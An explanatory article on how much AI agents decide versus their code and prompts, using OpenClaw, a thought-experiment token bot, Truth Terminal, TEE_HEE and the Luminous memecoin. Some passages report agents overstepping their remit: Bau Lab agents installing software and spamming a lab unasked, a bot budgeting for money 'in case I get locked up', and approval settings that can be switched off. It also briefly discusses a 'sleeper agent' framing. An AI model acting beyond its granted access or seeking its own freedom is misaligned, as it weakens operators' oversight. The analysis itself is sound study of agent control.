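# How autonomous are AI agents? What people fix in code and prompts, and what the model decides

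## How an AI agent is built and which parts people write

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs repeatedly. The program carries out the action the model picks, gives the model the result, and prompts it for the next one. Businesses use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and hobbyists have given them social media accounts and cryptocurrency to spend. These hobbyist agents can read posts, reply to strangers, trade, and launch their own coins without a person operating them.

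People nonetheless made nearly everything around it. They wrote the program and the instructions that the model reads before it acts, decided how often the program should run, and put money into the account it spends from. The bot launched the coin, and people built the system for launching coins, but neither fact settles who decided what. Launching a coin involves perhaps a dozen smaller decisions, such as when to act, whether to launch anything, what to call it, and how much to spend. People can make some of these decisions and the model others.

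### One run, from start to finish

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count a system as an agent if it works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. They distinguish the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which adds tools and memory. Other writers divide the two differently or don't distinguish them, and "framework" is a convenient word for all the human-written software around the model.

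OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Its public documentation is detailed enough for a reader to follow a whole run.

An agent often starts running when a person sends it a message, but it can also be started by a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it without a new message. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page gives a default interval of 30 minutes for most set-ups. At each heartbeat, the framework sends the model the same fixed instructions to read the file HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, follow it strictly, and return a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. If the file holds only headings and blank lines, the code skips the run without calling the model. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. An operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent)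 could easily miss this difference in whether code or the model makes the decision.

Next the framework assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* page, this includes guidance on using the tools, standing advice on how to work, the working folder, the date, and several plain-text files from the operator's workspace. One of these files, SOUL.md, is a personality file with standing instructions on who the agent is and how it should behave. By default, OpenClaw's code cuts any single file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000.

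The model then returns text, which may include a tool call. A tool is an action that the framework lets the model request, such as running a command or sending a payment. A tool call names the tool and fills in the details, but it doesn't carry out the action.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page, code checks that each tool call matches the format the tool requires before the call runs, and any plug-in that the operator has installed for the purpose can block it. The *Exec approvals* page describes a further check for commands on a real machine. A command runs only if the policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, where the operator requires approval, a person approves it. One setting skips approvals. Whether a person sees an action before it happens therefore depends on a configuration that another person chose in advance.

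If the call passes, the framework executes it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four ways for this loop to end. The model can end it by calling a tool that declares the task complete or by answering in plain text without calling any tool. Otherwise, code written by the programmers ends it after three failed recovery attempts in a row or when the number of turns reaches a limit. OpenClaw also has a time limit for each attempt by a model, which is 48 hours by default and which the operator can remove.

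The loop that runs an agent can be short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows the complete loop of a working coding agent in 18 lines of code, and *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same few lines to run agents that move about and handle objects.

### The same loop in notation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop down in a form that later papers borrowed. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The context is everything that has happened so far:

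$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The next action follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in that context. *ReAcTree* (2025) puts the language model in the place of the policy and separates out the text that people supply at the start:

$$a_t \sim p_{LLM}(\cdot \mid P, g, c_t)$$

Here $P$ is the initial prompt, $g$ is the goal in ordinary language, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model assigns probabilities and software then picks according to them, so the same context can lead to different actions.

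People usually write $P$ and $g$. They also write the list of tools, which determines what an action can do, and the code that turns an action into an observation. The observation itself may contain material from any source, such as a price, an error message or a stranger's post. The probabilities $p_{LLM}$ come from training. Engineers at an AI company chose the data and the rewards, but they did not set the probability of each token by hand. The action $a_t$ is produced only during the run.

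Over a long run, the operator's share of the context shrinks. The context $c_t$ contains all the earlier actions, so by step fifty the model may be reading mostly its own output and the results of its requests, with the operator's paragraph somewhere at the top. Yao and colleagues also let the model add "thoughts", which are steps written in language that don't affect the environment and bring back no observation. Thoughts stay in the context, so a plan the model wrote at step two can shape what it does at step nine.

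### From Auto-GPT to current agents

For all their main results, Yao and colleagues used an existing model, Google's PaLM-540B, without training it further. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each written by a person. In *From Language to Action*, Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025) group ReAct with Reflexion and Toolformer as early systems that ran a single model in a decision loop, and note that such systems often struggled to track a changing environment.

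Two open-source programs introduced the public to AI agents in spring 2023. In Auto-GPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, the user typed in a name, a role and a few goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 then proposed commands one at a time, and the user approved each one unless they had turned on a continuous mode. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list and repeated three model calls in a fixed order: do the top task, create new tasks and reorder the list. The model wrote the tasks, but Nakajima's script set up the list and repeatedly called the model to add to it.

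Both were notorious for getting stuck in loops. Yao and colleagues had already reported a model repeating the same thought and action without finding a way out. Programmers have since written code to interrupt such loops. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* computes a fingerprint of every tool call. When the same fingerprint appears three times in the last twenty calls, the framework blocks the tool for that turn and adds a warning to the conversation advising a different approach.

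The larger change has been in training. Reid and colleagues say agents began improving rapidly in late 2024 and attribute much of this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers let a model attempt tasks whose outcome a program can check and reinforce whatever led to success. Some builders now strip the framework down, the opposite of Auto-GPT's approach. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Mini-SWE-Agent, whose designers kept the loop bare to see how far a capable model can make up for missing scaffolding. Know-how that people once had to write into the prompt, such as when to search again or how to recover from an error, now comes largely from training, so it is harder to find by reading an agent's files.

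### A bot that launches a token

A worked example needs a few terms from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and that is very hard to alter unnoticed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys and signs transactions for its user. It defines a token as a digital representation of value or rights that the ledger tracks, and a smart contract as a program on the blockchain that runs when a transaction triggers it. A memecoin is a token whose price depends mainly on a joke or a story. The *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* (February 2025) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, attributes their value mainly to market demand and speculation and finds that they typically have little or no use.

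Launching a memecoin can take a single signed transaction if a ready-made smart contract exists. Any program that holds the wallet's key can send such a transaction without a human, and NIST warns that these transactions are hard to reverse.

Suppose an operator writes this text and stores it under the name TASK: "Read the newest posts. If a joke is spreading, launch a token named after it. If not, post one reply and stop." The program around it could look like this.

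```
 1  every 30 minutes:                                      CODE
 2    context = TASK + notes + newest_posts(50)            CODE
 3    repeat at most 10 times:                             CODE
 4      tool = model.pick_tool(context)                    PROMPT
 5      if tool is none: end the run                       CODE
 6      if tool is launch_token:                           CODE
 7        name = model.write_name(context)                 MODEL
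 8        if launched_today: result = "refused"            CODE
 9        else: result = launch(name, supply=1000000000)   CODE
10      else:                                              CODE
11        text = model.write_text(context)                 MODEL
12        result = run(tool, text)                         CODE
13      context = context + tool + result                  CODE
```

CODE marks a line that the program fixes, so the model has no influence on how it works. On the line marked PROMPT, the model produces the answer, but TASK steers it heavily because the operator used it to describe when to launch a token. MODEL marks the lines where the operator left the answer open, such as the token's name. The labels are matters of degree, since TASK still narrows the name to jokes in the feed, which strangers wrote. The example uses two separate calls to make the labels easier to see,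 but real frameworks usually get the tool and its details in one reply.

"Chosen by the model" means only that the action came from the model's probabilities and that neither the code nor the prompt had settled it. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that they use words like "planning" and "reasoning" to describe patterns of output, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

Ten of the thirteen lines are pure code, and the proportion is even higher in real agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which classed about 1.6% of the codebase as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as operational machinery. These figures don't measure shares of the decision-making, because the model is not in the codebase. Line 7 is short because it sends the question to a very large neural network, and the line's length doesn't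 indicate how much that network decides.

If the model in the thirteen-line bot's loop could not choose tools, the bot would be a workflow, in which code fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills in a blank. For example, every day at noon the program might read the feed, get a name from the model and launch a token under that name. The coin would look the same from the outside as one from the original bot, and a newspaper could still report that an AI had launched it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) finds the same range among tools for programmers. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call. Agentless and AutoCodeRover call the model at fixed points in a sequence that the code controls. In a larger group, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, the model selects the tools and directs the exploration.

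### What code forbids and what a prompt discourages

Code and prompts constrain an agent in different ways. Suppose the bot has four tools, which let it read more posts, write a post, save a note, or launch a token. A run that uses all ten of its steps can take any of $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences. Removing the launch tool leaves $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. More importantly, it reduces the bot's chance of launching a token through its tools to zero, whatever tendencies the model picked up in training and whatever anyone writes in the feed.

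A prompt changes how likely each of the 1,048,576 sequences is but leaves all of them possible. Suppose that TASK makes one tool 99% likely at each of the ten steps along a certain path. About 90% of runs ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$) will then follow that path to the end. Counting an agent's options is therefore a poor way to measure how much the model decides, because most runs can be the same even when a million sequences are possible.

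A bot that wakes every 30 minutes makes 48 runs a day, so if about a tenth of runs leave the path, four or five do so each day. Longer runs are more likely to leave it. After a hundred steps at 99% each, only about 37% of runs are still on the path. Similarly, if the operator asks the bot in the prompt never to launch a token, and this lowers the chance of a launch to one in a thousand at each step, the chance of at least one launch over the day's 480 steps is still about 38%. The per-step odds are invented for illustration, and a real model probably wouldn't hold steady at 99%. Unlike a request in a prompt, a rule in code that covers every route to the action keeps the chance at zero however long the agent runs.

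OpenClaw's developers built their framework around this difference. The *System prompt* page states, "Risk is enforced at runtime, not in prompt prose." The default prompt therefore tells the model to act on requests immediately and continue until the work is done or blocked, without telling it to seek extra permission. The approval settings are meant to restrain the agent instead. When an agent running on these defaults pushes ahead, it is partly following instructions the developers wrote. An operator who loosens the approvals leaves those instructions in place while weakening the limits on what the agent can do.

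Other set-ups also rely on the prompt to restrain the agent. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes two versions of a coding loop that had the same design on paper. In the team's own program, code controlled which tools the agents could call. After the team rebuilt the loop inside Claude Code, the limits on tool use and on how agents interact were enforced only by instructions to the model.

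### Parts that the model writes

So far people have written the code and the prompt, and the model has supplied actions. In current agents, the model can also write some of the code and the prompt. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's kit for building agents divides the work: developers write one file of standing instructions, the model writes a second file of memories, and the framework puts the memories back into the prompt at each new session. The model can also write a script that launches other agents, up to 1,000 in total and 16 at a time. A model can therefore write the workflow that is supposed to leave it no choice of steps. The scientific software team got its workflow scripts by prompting Claude, which it supervised closely for one script and very little for another.

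The model can also write parts of its own personality file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is a page of prose, written by people, that instructs the agent to have opinions and to be "resourceful before asking". It ends by calling the file "yours to evolve" and asking the agent to update it, and a separate line asks the agent to tell the user about any change. After a month of use, a sentence in SOUL.md may come from the template, the operator, or an earlier edit by the model, and all three look alike in the next prompt. Someone who traces an action to a sentence in the prompt therefore still needs to know who wrote that sentence and when. Even if the model wrote it, people gave the model the editing tool and permission to use it.

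### Tracing a decision

A decision trace separates these influences by recording the answers to six questions about a run: who or what started it, set its goal, chose the steps, wrote the content, approved the actions, and could have stopped it. Each answer is one or more of five sources: a human at the time, the code, the prompt, the model's training, or the model's choice during the run. The trace below is for a night on which the thirteen-line bot launches a token.

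| Question | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | The 30-minute timer fired | Code |
| Who set the goal? | The operator, earlier, in TASK | Prompt |
| Who chose the steps? | The model, largely as TASK suggests | Prompt and model's choice |
| Who wrote the content? | The model wrote the token's name | Model's choice and training |
| Who approved the launch? | The once-a-day check; no person looked | Code |
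| Who could have stopped it? | The operator by switching it off, the check on line 8, or the model by not calling the tool | Human, code, model's choice |

Training and the model's choice are the hardest pair to separate, because every choice comes from probabilities that training produced. Running the model many times helps to separate them. If it proposes a frog pun in almost every run, whatever the operator puts in TASK, the pun is a habit from training. If fifty runs from the same context give forty different names, the specific name was determined in that run. Changing one sentence of the prompt and running the bot again similarly tests how much the prompt contributed. If an event happened once, in public, with a model that the company has since withdrawn, none of these tests may be available, and the trace then has to leave the source of the choice unknown.

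"Autonomous" also has two meanings. Operational autonomy means carrying out steps without a human choosing or approving each one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in roughly this sense, for the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and published scales of agent autonomy mostly grade the same thing. Operational autonomy depends on the design as well as the model. The paper contrasts an agent's adaptive decisions with "following a set plan", and an operator can lower the level of autonomy by adding an approval step or raise it by removing one. Goal autonomy means setting one's own ends rather than pursuing someone else's. The token bot has plenty of operational autonomy but no goal autonomy in launching tokens, because that was the operator's idea.

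Plenty of behaviour falls between the two. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents that needed email, installed and configured a mail program, and wrote down the procedure for later. According to the lab, nobody had told them how. When the mail connection crashed at three in the morning, they repaired it without being asked. Another agent sent introductions to everyone in the lab until someone told it to stop. These are the lab's own anecdotes, and they don't include the agents' prompts, which could well have contained a line about being resourceful. Taken at face value, they show agents setting intermediate goals, such as getting a working mailbox, to serve the larger goal people had given them of being useful assistants. A clear case of goal autonomy would need a goal that does not trace back to the operator's instructions,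 the framework's default text or an outsider's suggestion, and even then a sceptic could attribute it to training.

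## Truth Terminal: a bot said to have created a coin

Truth Terminal is an AI bot with an account on X (formerly Twitter). In October 2024 its posts helped raise the market value of a memecoin named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, from a few thousand dollars to several hundred million within days. A stranger created the coin, though people often say the bot created it and became a millionaire. The bot's builder, a New Zealand artist and web designer named Andy Ayrey, trained the model, approved its posts and controlled its money.

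### From the Infinite Backrooms to X

In March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website of automated conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Pirate Wires, a media company that profiled him in 2025, Ayrey's prompts primed one copy with talk of consciousness and self-awareness and made the other imitate a computer. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, adds that his script encouraged both copies to let their imaginations run free, gave them Ctrl+C as a safeword, and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous, though he never stepped in.

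About 9,000 conversations followed. Roughly a third drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas, and in one the two copies made up a religion around goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey and Claude wrote a mock-academic paper about that conversation, which Ayrey published on 20 April 2024, according to the chronology in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The models had come up with the religion, but it would probably have stayed one odd transcript among many if Ayrey hadn't singled it out.

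According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Ayrey fine-tuned Claude for these conversations. A reader corrected this beneath the post, explaining that he only gave Claude long, strange prompts, some of which other copies of Claude had helped to write. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of texts. Ayrey did fine-tune the model behind Truth Terminal, but sources disagree about which model that was. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, names Claude 3, probably through confusion with Infinite Backrooms. The introduction to Ayrey's interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, names the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and most other accounts agree. Several specify Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, and the bot had been posting since 17 June.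 Ayrey must have begun with an earlier Llama and may have switched later.

Accounts of the training data differ too. Pirate Wires reported that Ayrey wanted an AI clone of himself and trained it on his own chats with Claude. A mistake in his code included far too many of the moments when something he said had made Claude refuse, and these dominated the data. He had hoped the clone would show his curious and reflective side, but it behaved like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, he instead used about 500 of the strangest Infinite Backrooms conversations together with the goatse paper. Ayrey told Agnew that the training data was a corruption of his own chats and came to "maybe 500 megabytes". This favours the Pirate Wires version, though he could have mixed in the other material as well.

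The coding mistake may also have contributed to the coin's name. Pirate Wires gives memes about goatse as an example of what Claude had refused to make, so copying in extra refusals would have put more references to goatse into the data. The bot's personality came out of training, through an error in a program that a person had written, and neither Ayrey nor the model chose it.

Ayrey's software then connected the model to X. It showed the model a simulated computer terminal with a command for posting, and fixed text warning that the model sometimes got stuck on one line of thought. The text continued, "REMEMBER TO RETURN BACK TO TWITTER, ALWAYS." The prompt was therefore a major reason the bot posted so steadily.

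For almost three weeks the bot's posts didn't mention goatse. On 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later it mentioned goatse for the first time in its reply, and it kept returning to the subject. The LessWrong reconstruction compares this to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. That term comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained the trigger in, and nobody appears to have done so here. A simpler explanation is that training had made goatse a likely topic, a crude question prompted the bot to mention it, and the bot's earlier posts then kept it in the context.

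### The $50,000 grant

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among the bot's first few dozen followers. In early July Ayrey posted an image of text the bot had generated about what it would do with $5 million, and Andreessen responded by calling for Truth Terminal to be freed. He then asked the bot about its plans and the money it needed.

The bot replied with a budget. It asked for its own processor because the existing set-up cost about $60 a month to run. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs quotes the other items: $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up". The bot also pitched a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin and asked for an address.

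The bot posted a bitcoin address with a stray word on the end. Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever* quotes Ayrey admitting that he "had to help the little guy trim the word 'reflections'" from it. A language model can't work out a valid bitcoin address by itself, so the address presumably came from text that Ayrey's set-up had supplied. The bot had written the budget, but the money went to Ayrey's wallet, so the bot couldn't spend any of the grant without him.

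Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were competing for its attention. Andreessen approached the bot first, so no nudge was needed to start the exchange, but Ayrey may have nudged the bot afterwards. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reported that Ayrey decided whom the bot interacted with, so he at least allowed the negotiation to continue.

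The bot pitched its token while negotiating the grant, before it had any money, and the grant did not pay for GOAT. But Andreessen's firm later wrote, in its summary of the podcast *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT.

### Who created GOAT

On 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus and vowed to keep writing about it until it existed. Just over an hour later, going by the times in the LessWrong reconstruction, an X user replied with a link to a new coin of that name. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* reports that someone had issued it for under $2 on Pump.fun, a website for making memecoins. Horowitz and Andreessen also attribute the coin to an anonymous developer, and Ayrey has said he had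 no part in creating it.

The bot therefore contributed only the name and the joke to the launch, and a human stranger launched the coin. Two bots did make another token, Luminous, after a human asked them to.

Reports conflict on whether the bot then promoted the coin of its own accord. The Information reported that it did so immediately and without prompting from Ayrey. In the LessWrong reconstruction, about two hours after the coin appeared, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed GOAT and would buy some, and the bot formally endorsed the coin in reply twelve minutes later. CoinDesk quotes a post dated 10 October, apparently from before Ayrey's question, in which the bot called Goatseus Maximus a great meme and said it was happy to see it take off. The bot seems to have praised the meme without Ayrey's prompting, although traders were already sending it the coin's address.

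CoinDesk also wrote that the bot absorbed the traders' messages into its training data. Ayrey is very unlikely to have retrained a model of that size in the two hours between the coin's appearance and the endorsement. His software more likely put the messages in the prompt, where they could affect the next post.

Buyers drove up the coin's market capitalisation, which is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins and can be far more than the holders could sell them for. GOAT started at about $4,000, by Squiffs' account, and CoinDesk put it at just over $1.8 million before the bot began posting about the coin itself on 11 October. Traders were therefore already betting that the bot would endorse the coin. Its market capitalisation had reached $300 million by 16 October and passed $500 million within ten days of launch. Pirate Wires gives a later peak of $1.3 billion.

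### How the bot can write posts that Ayrey approves

In July 2024 Ayrey said that he approved the bot's posts before publication, but that its thinking, replies, memories and conversations were solely its own. Some descriptions of the bot leave out his approval of posts. Squiffs, for example, described the X profile as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", while also mentioning that the bot had human operators.

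Ayrey's description of his working method shows how both statements can be true. He told Agnew that he selects branches, which are alternative continuations of the same text, and steers towards the ones that seem new. A person working this way can generate several continuations, keep one and generate more from there. The model writes every word, but the person decides which words anyone sees and which the model builds on.

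The notation from the previous section makes the division exact. Let $p_{LLM}(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the model drafts post $x$ in context $c$, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that Ayrey approves that draft. The probability that the next published post is $x$ is then

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{LLM}(x \mid c)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p_{LLM}(y \mid c)\,a(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every post the model could draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of drafts praise a coin, and that Ayrey approves all of those but only one in ten of the rest. Coin posts would then make up about 34% of the published feed ($0.05 / 0.145$), although he had not written a word of them. If each published post also enters the context for the next one, his choices gradually change what the model drafts.

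Approval also has limits, since Ayrey can only publish drafts the model produces. After GOAT took off, he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling." Picking among drafts no longer helped, because they were all about coins. By then, strangers' messages had taken over much of the prompt. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey could still withhold posts or change what the model read. He said he would have to rethink how mentions worked, and he eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts.

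Here is the trace for the 11 October endorsement, assuming Ayrey was still approving posts, as Blockworks reported that month.

| Question | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | Ayrey asked about GOAT, after traders had sent the bot its address | Human at the time |
| Who set the goal? | Training had produced the goatse fixation, and Ayrey's question made the coin the subject | Training and human at the time |
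| Who chose the steps? | Ayrey's software offered a posting command, and the model replied with an endorsement | Code, prompt and model's choice |
| Who wrote the content? | The model | Model's choice and training |
| Who approved the post? | Ayrey | Human at the time |
| Who could have stopped it? | Ayrey, by withholding the post, or the model, by declining to endorse | Human at the time and model's choice |

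The row on content can't separate the effects of training from the model's choice. Running the same question repeatedly would help here too, and would also show whether Ayrey had picked one enthusiastic draft from a mixed batch.

### Who controls the money

Promoters and fans sent their own coins to the bot's wallet, and by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, valued the portfolio at $43 million, most of which could not be sold quickly without crashing the coins' prices. The phrase "AI millionaire" refers to these holdings, but people held the keys to the wallets.

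People made the financial decisions about Fartcoin, another memecoin that the bot's posts inspired. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed in early January 2025 how to manage the assets without disturbing the market, then accepted an anonymous offer for a private sale. The sale moved 15 million Fartcoin out of the wallet. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the buyer had to agree to hold them responsibly. The bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, according to Pirate Wires, but a person with the keys would have had to sign the transfer.

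Also in January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Human custodians help the foundation make contracts for the bot. He did this partly for tax reasons, as lawyers were looking for a way to assign the coins to the bot without leaving him a huge tax bill based on their paper value. Ayrey described the foundation as a temporary step toward making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. For now, it spreads control over the money among more people and gives the model no new power to spend.

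The project has since moved away from coin promotion. Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research lab, runs a forum where people talk with the bot in the hope of teaching it to be kinder. In the 2025 profile, Ayrey still mentioned posts that he doesn't let it publish. The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, an undated directory entry, lists the bot as live and "semi-autonomous".

### TEE_HEE and proof that the operator can't post

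What is known about Ayrey's role comes largely from Ayrey himself. He could have written the endorsement, and readers on X would have had no way to tell. Nous Research, an AI developer, argued that bots like Truth Terminal "cannot prove their autonomy" for this reason. An operator's promise to leave the account alone doesn't help, because nobody can check that the operator no longer knows the password. Nous Research worked with members of Teleport and Flashbots to build TEE_HEE, a bot whose operators could not log in to its account.

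The name TEE_HEE refers to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The computer's owner can switch the TEE off but can't read its memory or change the program inside. TEE_HEE used TDX, Intel's TEE technology, and took over its account in stages.

1. The developers gave the program inside the TEE the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, made up a new password inside the TEE and changed the old one to it. From then on the developers were locked out of the email.
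2. The program logged in to X through an automated browser and replaced that password in the same way. It attached the captured email account, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions. The developers could no longer reset the password or post from a device that was still logged in.
3. The program obtained an access token, which here means a digital pass that lets software post without using the password each time, and used it to post every 30 minutes.
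4. Straight after the password change, the hardware produced a signed certificate, called a remote attestation. It contained the account's name and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software running inside. A chain of signatures leading back to Intel showed that the certificate came from genuine hardware.

Anyone can then build the published source code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. If they match, the program controlling the account was built from the published code. The bot's cryptocurrency wallet needed fewer steps, because the program generated the private key inside the TEE and never released it.

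Readers have to trust Ayrey about who wrote a Truth Terminal post, but they can check that TEE_HEE's posts come from a program that gets its text from a language model, and that the operators can't insert their own. As far as the hardware can be trusted, this proves that no human wrote the post. The developers could write whatever they liked into the program before the launch, but they couldn't secretly change it afterwards.

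The proof has one large gap, which Nous Research acknowledges. The language model ran outside the TEE, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models. Someone who controlled that service could have sent back a sentence of their own, and the program would have posted it under a valid certificate. The lockout was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program printed the passwords to a log so that a human administrator could recover the account.

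The certificate establishes who can use the account. It doesn't support Nous Research's much stronger conclusion that an AI without one is not an agent but "just a sophisticated puppet." A programmer could put 336 finished sentences in a TEE, along with code that posts one every 30 minutes for a week. The hardware would certify this program just as it certified TEE_HEE, and nobody could interfere with it, yet a person would have chosen every word and the time of every post. Conversely, an agent can choose all its own steps on a machine whose owner knows every password. To find out who makes the decisions, a reader has to look at the published code, and in TEE_HEE's case people chose the model, the instructions and the half-hour timer.

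## Luminous: a token made by two bots after a human asked

On 8 November 2024, two bots issued a memecoin called Luminous (LUM) on Farcaster, a social network popular with cryptocurrency users. One bot thought up the token and the other launched it, whereas Truth Terminal had only inspired GOAT, which a stranger created. A Farcaster user had asked for Luminous in a public post, though articles soon described it as the first token AI agents had made without human involvement.

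Aether, the bot that thought up the token, runs on a model from Anthropic. Its maker, Martin, co-founded an online community called Higher and gave the bot context about the community and its values. According to Bankless' *Farcaster*, an article on the network's first agents, Aether's wallet held nearly $150,000 from donations, subscriptions and digital artworks, and the bot had offered 59 small bounties for tasks such as making art. The other bot, Clanker, creates a token when anyone tags it and supplies a name. Two developers, Jack Dishman and one known as Proxy, put Clanker online on the day the token launched.

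### The request and the launch

*Sorry, I set off the AI agents*, by the Farcaster user ting, gives the fullest timeline, in UTC. At 20:43, Clanker issued its first token, also called Clanker. Within the next hour and a half, a user called naaate posted in Aether's channel, asking Aether to invent a token, including its name, symbol and a concept for its picture, and to launch it by tagging Clanker.

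In *Lum*, naaate recalls that Clanker "jumped the gun" and created a token called Cosmic Meme to announce the one Aether had yet to name. naaate's request was addressed to Aether but also tagged Clanker, which probably triggered the mistake. Aether then proposed Luminous, "a token that represents the collective brilliance of human-ai collaboration", and Clanker deployed it at 22:10:51. naaate had made the suggestion while "only half-paying attention" and had no token ideas of their own.

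Aether only had to write a post containing Clanker's tag to do this, so it didn't need any blockchain software. The post worked like a tool call because another program was set up to act on it. Aether can make payments in the same way. When ting published the timeline, Aether offered a tip of 100 HIGHER, the community's token, and sent it by tagging a payment bot.

### How Clanker turns a post into a token

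By early 2025, Clanker handled each request in five steps.

1. A program received the text of the post and the account number of its author.
2. It passed them to Claude, which wrote a reply. If Claude read the post as a request for a token, the reply included a deployment command with the token's details.
3. Code searched the reply for that command. A stored record of earlier requests prevented duplicates.
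4. If the command was there, the code called a factory contract, a smart contract that makes new tokens from a template, and filled in the details.
5. The program posted the reply with a link to a page where people could trade the token.

The model therefore decides whether a post is a request and what name and symbol it contains. If the post is clear, the model has little to choose. In the case of Cosmic Meme, though, naaate's post contained no name, and Clanker's model most likely made one up.

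The template fixes nearly everything else. Clanker's *Legacy Deployments* describes the standard process for tokens that users requested through the bot in 2025. The new tokens go into a pool on Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts. Buyers put in WETH, a token version of the cryptocurrency ether, and take out the new token. The pool's certificate of ownership then goes to another contract, which has no function for withdrawing it, so neither Clanker nor the token's creator can empty the pool.

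| Feature | Standard setting in 2025 | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and symbol | Free choice | The post |
| Image | Optional | The post |
| Supply | 100 billion, with no way to make more | Template |
| Starting market value | 10 WETH | Template default |
| Place of trading | A Uniswap pool with a 1% fee | Template |
| Withdrawal from the pool | Impossible | Template |
| Reserve for the creator | None, or up to 30%, locked for at least 30 days | The post, within the template's limit |
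| Creator's share of the fees | 40% | Template |

The template also determines how the price responds to buyers. The starting price $p_0$ is 10 WETH divided by 100 billion tokens. If the pool covers every price above that, and leaving fees aside, the price once buyers have taken a fraction $f$ of the supply is

$$p = \frac{p_0}{(1-f)^2}$$

and they have paid $10f/(1-f)$ WETH in total. When half the supply is gone, buyers have paid 10 WETH and the price has quadrupled. The token's market capitalisation is then 40 WETH, although the pool holds only 10.

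Traders pay a 1% fee on every trade. Bankless' *Making Memecoins in Seconds with AI on Farcaster* reports that the creator gets 40% of the fees, so $1 million of trading earns the creator $4,000. naaate says that for Luminous, these fees went to Aether.

Clanker's developers have changed the template several times. Luminous has a supply of one million, Bankless reported a supply of one billion for new tokens later that month, and the 2025 figure was 100 billion. The bots chose none of these numbers. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025), a study of Farcaster, reports that people and bots had used Clanker to create 280,678 memecoins by 5 June 2025.

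### Who decided to launch, and who chose the name

The decision trace for Luminous separates two choices that the news reports ran together.

| Question | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | naaate posted in Aether's channel | Human at the time |
| Who set the goal? | naaate asked for a new token | Human at the time |
| Who chose the steps? | naaate specified them, and Clanker's template fixed the rest | Human at the time and code |
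| Who wrote the content? | Aether wrote the name, symbol and description, with Higher's values in its context | Model's choice, prompt and training |
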